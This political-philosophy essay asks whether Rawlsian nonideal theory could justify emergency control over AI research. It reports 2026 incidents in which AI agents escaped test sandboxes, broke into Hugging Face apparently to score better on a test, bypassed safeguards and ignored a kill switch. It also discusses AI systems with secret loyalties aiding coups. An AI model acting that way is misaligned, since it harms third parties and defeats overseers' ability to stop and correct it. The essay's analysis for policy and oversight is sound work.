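A government could make this possible by publishing the results of its tests on AI systems while withholding the details that would help someone build one. Outside researchers, including some who opposed the ban, could inspect those details and repeat the tests under supervision. The public would still have to trust these researchers to some extent, as it trusts experts on other technical subjects.

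Even without a ban, AI research may not be open. Leading AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders often cannot check what the companies say about their models. If a government banned some narrow lines of research but made companies disclose their safety tests, citizens could know more about the danger than they do without a ban.

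## What must an emergency measure do to restore equal liberty?

A government that bans a line of AI research will probably call the ban temporary. For Rawls, whether the ban is temporary affects whether it is justified, because a society below his threshold of reasonably favorable conditions may restrict basic liberties only as a step towards restoring them. Defenders of concentrated control who appeal to unfavorable conditions therefore have to show both how serious the danger is and how equal liberty would return.

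### Moving towards a just society

Rawls assigns such steps to nonideal theory. Ideal theory describes the just society they should lead to, assuming favorable conditions and citizens who comply with that society's principles.

The philosopher A. John Simmons complained in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that many writers used this distinction but few had examined it seriously. Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, summarizes the standards that Simmons, drawing on Rawls, sets for a policy under nonideal conditions:

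1. It must be morally permissible, which means that it does not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply.
2. It must be politically possible.
3. It must be likely to move the society in the right direction.
4. It must reduce more grievous injustices before less grievous ones.

Simmons judges each policy by its place in a strategy for removing all of a society's injustices. This sometimes favors a policy that makes things worse for a while, when the alternatives would permanently prevent a just society. Defenders of concentrated control can appeal to this reasoning, since extinction would do exactly that. But a dictatorship that nobody could remove would also permanently prevent a just society, so a harsh measure passes the third test only if there is a believable way to reverse it.

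Hendrix is wary of such long-range strategies. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, he thinks power shapes people's beliefs, including political theorists' beliefs about justice. He suggests that it may be best to begin with injustices we already know how to reduce. His argument is a good reason to distrust a government that takes away liberties now because its advisers predict a freer society in twenty years. It is a weaker objection to measures against extinction, because people do not need a theory of the ideal society to know that extinction would be terrible.

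### Why the prisoners example permits so little

In Rawls's example, city-states agree by treaty to enslave their prisoners of war instead of killing them. This doesn't show that nonideal theory can permit almost anything, because Rawls attaches several conditions. He limits how harsh the slavery may be and how long it may last, and he assumes that the city-states are roughly equal in power and that their free citizens, any of whom might become a prisoner, accept the treaty. He also expects the city-states to abandon the slavery in time, because exchanging prisoners would be better for everyone.

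The prisoners themselves must also be better off. Rawls thinks slavery and serfdom in their familiar forms are tolerable only when they relieve even worse injustices. He rejects the arguments that slavery is permissible because the owners gain more than the slaves lose or because it supports a higher culture.

A close parallel would be two rival states that have been assassinating each other's AI researchers and agree to intern them instead. Internment would still be unjust, but the researchers on both sides would be better off, and the states might later agree to send them home. Concentrated control is different because it would take liberties from people who already have them. Council members would also be unlikely to lose their own liberty under the rules they made, whereas any citizen who accepted the treaty on prisoners might be taken prisoner.

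### Four requirements for emergency power

Rawls does not draw up rules for emergency powers, but his conditions imply at least four:

- A stated end. Citizens cannot tell whether a measure is leading back to equal liberty unless the government says what would have to be true for the measure to stop.
- A time limit. A restriction must go no further than necessary, and officials may be wrong about what is necessary. With a time limit, the people who want to continue the restriction have to make their case again.
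- Review by someone other than the holder of the power. The people with less liberty must be able to accept the arrangement, and they have little reason to accept officials as judges of their own conduct.
- Surviving means of reversal. A promise to restore liberty is worth little unless a legislature, a court, voters or protesters could force the government to keep it.

Outside review is especially important when the government asking for emergency power helped create the danger. McLaughlin observes that theories of climate justice rarely discuss extinction, because any acceptable limit on warming would be far below the level that risked it. Extinction becomes relevant only after governments and others have neglected their duties for a long time. If officials let AI companies race for years and then declared an emergency, citizens would have good reason to want someone else to check what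 those officials did next.

The Roman dictatorship is one of three well-known models that meet these requirements to different degrees. A consul could name a dictator to deal with a specific problem, usually a war. The dictator served for at most six months, and the ordinary magistrates stayed in office. Rome used dictators repeatedly until 202 BC, and they generally gave up their power on time. It then appointed none for 120 years, until Sulla, backed by an army, revived the office in 82 BC with no time limit. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The six-month limit stopped working once a dictator's soldiers were loyal to him rather than to the republic.

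Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorism in mind. The president could act alone for about a week. Congress could then approve the emergency for two months by a simple majority, but it would need 60% of the votes for the next two months, 70% for the two after that and 80% for every later renewal. After six months, 21 of 100 senators could therefore end the emergency by voting against renewal. Opposition members would hold a majority on the committees overseeing it.

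Existing American law does almost the opposite. The president can renew a national emergency every year and veto a congressional resolution to end it. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, so 34 senators can keep an emergency going. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

The third model is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries. Under it, a government may suspend some rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may suspend them only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the other members which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, including freedom of thought and religion and freedom from torture and slavery.

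| Requirement | Roman dictatorship | Ackerman's proposal | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated end | A specific task | Recovery from a terrorist attack | The end of a threat to the nation's life |
| Time limit | Six months | Two months, with harder renewals | None in figures |
| Outside review | Little during the term | Congress, opposition-led committees and courts | Other members and a United Nations committee |
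| Means of reversal | Other magistrates and a citizen army | A growing share of Congress can refuse renewal | Depends on each country |

Article 4 protects conscience more strongly than the vote, much as Rawls does. A government could therefore postpone elections and remove the main way to end the emergency. The article also forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on the basis of race, sex, religion and some other grounds, but not nationality. A rule against Chinese researchers might therefore not violate this part of the article. The treaty would also do little to bind the two leading AI powers to each other, because the United States has ratified it but China has only signed it.

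Ackerman's proposal fits a terrorist attack better than a danger that lasts for decades. A fifth of the legislators, perhaps funded by AI companies, could end a research ban while the danger was as great as ever. A government could reduce this problem by putting chip monitoring and safety tests into ordinary law, since they do not restrict a basic liberty. Only measures that do restrict one would then need Ackerman's growing majorities. Even then, some necessary restrictions might lapse too soon.

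### Do emergency powers lapse in practice?

*State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine out of ten constitutions provide for emergencies. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one in early May 2020, during the Covid pandemic. Most of these countries did not become dictatorships, so declaring an emergency does not usually destroy a democracy.

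However, it may make decline more likely. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, about 7 in 100 would erode in a year under an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and years but put the increase at 59%, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

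The comparison also cannot fully separate the effects of an emergency from those of its causes, because the wars, coups and terrorist attacks that lead governments to declare emergencies can damage democracy in other ways. The 2019 version compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* argues that claims about how terrorism causes democratic decline lack a solid basis in theory or evidence, and it tentatively puts more weight on the growth of the state and the damage to democratic politics than on emergency powers. If that is right, a time limit on a decree will not help much when the government keeps the police force and databases it built during the emergency.

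Bjørnskov and Voigt find that countries take longer to return to their previous condition when an emergency gives the executive much more power. They also find that governments use emergencies to restrict the media, even where the constitution protects media freedom. In their research on natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, after allowing for the number of people each disaster affected. Badly governed countries may be more likely to have such constitutions, so the powers may not have caused the deaths, but the finding does not support the view that broader powers save lives.

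A ruler can also use a real disaster to gain power. Soon after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, a hurricane struck the country. He used it to impose martial law, seize bank accounts and collect emergency taxes, and he went on to rule for decades. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. He also changed the constitution to give the presidency more power, and those changes remained after the emergency ended in 2018. Spain's constitution guards against this by forbidding anyone to begin amending it during an emergency.

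Governments can also avoid emergency rules by using executive decrees, which Bjørnskov and Voigt find can substitute for a formal state of emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, while a series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Strict limits on formal emergencies will therefore achieve little if ordinary law lets a leader do the same things.

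The pandemic also provides evidence that checks can work. *The Bound Executive* describes courts that balanced individual rights against public health and insisted that governments follow proper procedures. Legislatures oversaw the response and passed new laws, and local governments resisted central ones. Amanda Edgell and her coauthors studied 144 countries in *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021) and found no sign that countries with more violations of democratic standards had fewer deaths. Free institutions seem able to handle at least some emergencies without being suspended.

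Soldiers who seize power to "save" democracy have a worse record. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo examined 12 coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised to restore democracy. According to Cliffipedia's *Democratic backsliding*, few led quickly to competitive elections, and fewer led to a better democracy. The sample is small, but in these cases a group with weak checks made the same promise that a council in charge of AI would make.

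### Slate's paradox

People often forgive a government for breaking the rules in an emergency because they saw the danger for themselves. In *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, Slate (2023) points out that this cannot happen when a government acts early and prevents the catastrophe, because nobody observes the emergency that was supposed to justify its actions. He argues that existing theories give little guidance here because they deal with threats that have already arrived and rely on approval afterwards. He draws on the Talmud's discussion of preventing a catastrophe to develop a theory of how governments may act on foresight.

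A Boston Review essay on Covid policy describes a similar problem, the "preparedness paradox". Social distancing may have slowed the virus until vaccines arrived, but because it prevented the worst outcomes, people came to doubt that it had been worthwhile. Researchers could at least compare countries that responded to Covid differently, but a single worldwide council on AI would allow no such comparison.

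A calculation shows how little people could learn from success. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the danger from AI is real. If it is, there is a 4% chance of catastrophe over ten years of concentrated control, and if it isn't, there is none. Ten years pass safely. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the danger was real is now

0.5 × 0.96 / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%.

The safe decade hardly changes the estimate, and it would also be weak evidence that control had worked. Suppose the danger is real, but people think it equally likely that control cut the decade's risk from 10% to 4% or had no effect. Ten safe years would raise the probability that control had worked from 50% to only about 52%.

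Even an honest government could not prove that its emergency measures had been necessary, so a dishonest one could claim that they had been and still were. "Until AI is safe" is therefore a poor condition for ending an emergency. A government could instead publish predictions that outsiders can test before any catastrophe occurs, such as that models above a certain size will resist being shut down in sealed experiments. If independent researchers repeatedly found that they did not, the restriction based on that prediction would lapse unless the government could produce other evidence. The tests could miss a danger that appears only after a system is widely used, but citizens would have evidence to judge besides the absence of a disaster.

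Rawls also gives a reason not to rely on people's later approval of a measure. In his discussion of paternalism, he imagines a psychological process that would convert people to a different religion or philosophy against their wishes. He thinks nobody may impose this process on them, even though they would later sincerely accept their new beliefs. A government with advanced AI might be able to persuade its citizens that the emergency had been real and the council wise. Their approval would then be poor evidence that the council had acted justly.

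### What changes when rulers need fewer people?

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Many of the soldiers held back from using force. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The constitution gave the assembly the right to end martial law, but the vote might not have taken place if the soldiers had been determined to stop it.

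Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. People who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three main risks. Leaders might openly build AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone might give systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect and that passes to later systems they help build. A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at designing weapons, hacking or planning a coup.

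All three would make it easier to extend an emergency unlawfully. Officials can normally leak a secret order or carry it out slowly, and workers can go on strike, as South Koreans threatened to do that night. South Korea's earlier rulers had restored direct elections only under pressure from people they needed. A council that used AI for its police, its administration and most of its economy could stay in power past the legal deadline, because it would need little from the people who wanted it to leave.

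*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a reason to doubt that this could happen soon. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and particularly slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay is not a reply to Davidson and his coauthors, but it implies that rulers would still need many people for a long time. An army also needs vehicles, weapons and repairs, so better software would not replace it quickly. This objection is fairly strong against fears about a six-month emergency, but much weaker against fears about a treaty or council meant to last for decades.

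Human soldiers are unreliable defenders of democracy, since they have carried out hundreds of coups. An AI system that always refused illegal orders could be safer than a conscript who might obey them out of fear. Davidson and his coauthors want developers and governments to build such rules into AI systems and to let independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties. But in an emergency the council might decide which orders were legal, so the rules would have to refer to a court or legislature that the council could not dismiss.

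The chance of permanent control probably grows with time, because a government can replace more soldiers and officials with machines each year. In the earlier calculation, where control cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, that chance had to stay below 6.25%. Suppose each year of control adds a 1% chance that the leaders can no longer be removed. The total is about 2% after two years, passes 6.25% during the seventh year and reaches 9.6% after ten. If control prevented more catastrophes the longer it lasted, a longer term might be justified. But if the yearly chance rose as machines replaced more people, the total would pass 6.25% sooner. A time limit is therefore more important for AI than for most emergencies, and the measure has to expire while the government still depends on its citizens.

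### Could AI help citizens keep control?

AI could also make emergency power easier to supervise. A legislature with a small staff cannot read every detention order or inspect every data center, but AI systems could check thousands of orders against the law and flag the suspicious ones. An AI auditor might also examine a secret project, report only whether it had broken an agreed rule, and then be erased so that it could not reveal anything else. Citizens would no longer have to rely entirely on the word of the officials who wanted the project kept secret.

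This would work only if the council did not control the auditor. A system the council had trained might share the secret loyalty it was supposed to find. The legislature and the courts would need auditors from several developers, running on computers the council could not alter. They would also need AI about as capable as the council's own, which is difficult if the emergency measure is meant to restrict such systems to very few people.

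Detecting a violation also doesn't stop it. Everyone in South Korea knew within minutes that the president had declared martial law, but the outcome depended on whether anyone could make him withdraw it. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh license. If a legislature held one of the keys needed to issue that license, the council could lose its computing power when its legal authority expired. Nobody has shown that such a lock would withstand a government that had the chips and years to break it. A country that gave a council emergency powers over AI would still need human soldiers and officials in a position to refuse the council's orders.

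## Do the conditions of 2026 count as unfavorable?

A council with emergency powers over AI could be very hard to remove, so a country has good reason to ask first whether its ordinary institutions can cope. For Rawls, conditions are unfavorable only if a society could not establish the basic liberties even if it had the political will. The events of 2026 provide evidence about how dangerous AI has become and what free governments can do in response.

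### Escaped agents and uncertain forecasts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit security flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used an unknown flaw to get from its isolated test environment to the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined it.

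Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, European commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organizations that test models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that one OpenAI agent bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond when someone activated a "kill switch".

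OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model can reach this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra but limited access to its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Experts disagree widely about whether failures like these could end in extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, but a mean of about 14%, because some gave very high figures.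 WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These people were answering different questions, and the tournament and survey both predate the 2026 attacks.

They also disagree about how much time is left. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2050, if it does so this century. A month earlier, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

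### Could everyone accept this evidence?

Rawls lets a government limit a liberty to prevent disorder only if the evidence of the danger is evidence all citizens can accept. The evidence for the attacks themselves meets this standard. Investigators worked from computer records, outside organizations published their own reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic admitted the breaches even though doing so embarrassed them. A reasonable citizen can hardly deny that advanced agents sometimes escape their controls and harm people who never agreed to take part in a test.

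The attacks are much weaker evidence about extinction. People who agree on every detail of the Hugging Face attack could still disagree about whether later systems will pursue lasting aims of their own, or whether defenses will improve as quickly as attacks do. Amodei's figure is about 66 times the superforecasters', although his also covers outcomes other than extinction.

Supporters of strict controls might say that citizens need only agree on a minimum level of risk. Even a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which is a strong reason for safety tests, audits and monitored data centers. But even a 25% chance of that loss over several decades would not meet Rawls's standard for restricting a basic liberty.

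Some of the disagreement may be due to secrecy. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says Brussels learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and disclose what they find.

### What governments have been able to do

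The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate advanced models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November it asked for more details about the incidents.

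It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers the Hugging Face attack (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argues that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the European market, but some legal experts disagree. If the courts side with those experts, the law will have a gap. Legislators could close it, so the gap would not show that the EU is unable to regulate AI.

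US states have moved faster than Congress on AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules.

California's law, SB 53, still did not cover the first major case. As passed, it required a loss of control to be reported only if someone died or was injured, and there are no reports that the July attack hurt anyone. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, so the legislature had been able to pass a stronger law. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI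 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Enforcement is also uncertain. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's claim that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the claim is right and California does nothing, we would need to know whether officials lacked the staff and legal power to act or preferred not to.

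In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing law, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders oversee it. These cases may fail, but they show that officials can ask a court to stop dangerous work without declaring an emergency.

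Congress had passed much less. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November Democrats won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

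*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would give a new regulator power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast their models improve. It has supporters in both parties. None of the three bills has become law, but voters and legislators have been able to respond to the danger by ordinary political means.

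OpenAI's pause in training after the incident with the kill switch also shows that a halt is technically possible. But OpenAI can decide for itself when to resume, and a rival may continue in the meantime, so the pause doesn't show that companies can be trusted to keep to a halt.

China and the United States are at least talking. In September, they agreed to begin regular discussions (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They plan to exchange methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should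 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### The case that free institutions cannot cope

Those who think conditions are already unfavorable can point to how slowly governments act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over advanced models more than five years later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks that leading systems can complete reliably was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, task length would grow about twentyfold in 18 months, so the rules might apply to systems very different from those lawmakers had in mind.

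Haste can also produce bad laws. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test with an unreleased model.

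Regulation is slow partly because no legislature can rewrite a complicated law every four months. A legislature can instead pass one law that lets an agency update the technical limits, subject to court review, as many countries do for medicines and aircraft. Even the SAFE AI Act would give officials emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

Federal leaders have mostly resisted binding limits. In September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the accord's first deadlines are for the companies to hire external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

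Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The Justice Department has told its new AI task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

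The new Congress may be unable to overcome this resistance. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that vetoes, the filibuster and divisions among Democrats could stop many bills before the 2028 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes there to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto.

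This is mainly a lack of will, because the same institutions could pass strict laws if the president and a few more senators wanted them. The administration can also move quickly when it chooses to. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's Super Intelligence Force began work within weeks of the accord and told companies to report incidents. Hashim and his coauthors suggest that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If officials can hold back a model informally, the country has at least some capacity to regulate, but it lacks a law that defines this power and lets a court review how officials use it.

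The decline of democracy is a more serious reason to think conditions are unfavorable. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. In its 2026 report, V-Dem reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. Rawls's conditions include a society's political culture and its skill in running institutions, so a long enough decline could make conditions unfavorable even without AI.

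But this decline is a poor reason to concentrate power further. A country whose courts and legislature are already weak is less likely to take back emergency powers. The November elections, which gave the president's opponents both chambers of Congress, also suggest that American voters can still change who governs them.

Other countries have less capacity to make AI safer. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal. However much Australians want safer AI, their parliament has little control over how a company in California trains its models. In that respect, the danger comes from their circumstances rather than a failure of will. But Australians still have courts, newspapers and elections, and giving their own government unchecked power would do little to make the company more careful.

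### Too much state or too little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a narrow corridor, where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence and describes two ways a country could leave the corridor. A state with far better surveillance could become a "despotic Leviathan", which society can no longer restrain. Or AI could make companies and other private groups so capable that the state loses its authority and becomes an "absent Leviathan".

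They expect AI to change government at three levels:

- In individual decisions, software would replace officials who now use their own judgment. A welfare office might handle claims faster, but nobody there might be able to refuse an unjust order.
- In the structure of agencies, large integrated systems would replace offices that work separately. This could make the state more capable and also put more of it under the control of a few people.
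- In democratic feedback, AI would change how citizens tell the government what they want and how the government responds.

The argument is theoretical and concerns systems more capable than those that caused trouble in 2026. But the incidents show a mild form of the absent state. Private companies' agents got into other organizations' computers, and regulators sometimes learned of it from journalists. The president's informal influence over which models companies may release is a slight sign of the other danger, because citizens cannot easily check a power that no statute defines.

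This account complicates the unfavorable-conditions argument because the remedy could also make conditions unfavorable. AI could make them unfavorable by weakening the state, which seems to be a reason to give the state more power, but a state that took control with weak checks could leave the corridor on the other side. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and rules that adapt as the technology changes. If Congress hired hundreds of engineers to inspect AI companies, it should also give courts and legislators enough expertise to supervise the inspectors.

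### What would change the verdict?

At the end of 2026, conditions in the United States and the European Union are still reasonably favorable on the capacity reading. Courts hear cases against AI companies, voters can replace their legislators, and governments have lawful ways to control AI that they have barely tried. Someone who thinks danger alone can make conditions unfavorable might disagree, particularly if they accept the highest forecasts, but they would have to say how much danger is enough.

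This verdict could change. The table lists findings that would count against it.

| Finding | What it would show | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures pass strict limits and pay for enforcement, but companies still evade them | Will without capacity | Mostly untested |
| An AI system does irreversible damage before anyone with legal authority could stop it | No lawful procedure is fast enough | The July attack lasted days and did limited damage |
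| AI stops courts, elections or the press from working | Free institutions cannot operate | No known case |
| A rival state rejects all verification and comes close to superintelligence | Citizens cannot remove the danger through their own laws | Talks continue without a major breakthrough |

Limits on chip exports may provide an early test of the first finding. American law restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped get restricted chips into the country. In early December both chambers of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the allegations. If the government had too few inspectors because nobody would pay for them, it lacked the will to enforce the limits. Smuggling that continued after the government hired enough inspectors and required chips to report their location would be real evidence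 that it could not enforce them.

A very fast threat would be harder for a free society to deal with. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack ended. A court could not have stopped the agents in time, but a council that knew nothing about the attack could not have stopped them either. Legislators can prepare for fast threats by passing rules in advance, much as stock exchanges have rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. A law could require data centers to cut an AI system's internet connection as soon as the system left its test environment, and let a judge review the decision afterwards.

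The agent that did not respond to its kill switch is a warning that such automatic measures may fail. OpenAI still stopped the training run, so the incident does not show that people had completely lost control. If several independent shutdown methods failed in sealed tests, there would be a much stronger case that no lawful procedure could work after a system had escaped. A government would then have to prevent companies from building such systems, which it could do by limiting large training runs under ordinary law if it still had enough time.
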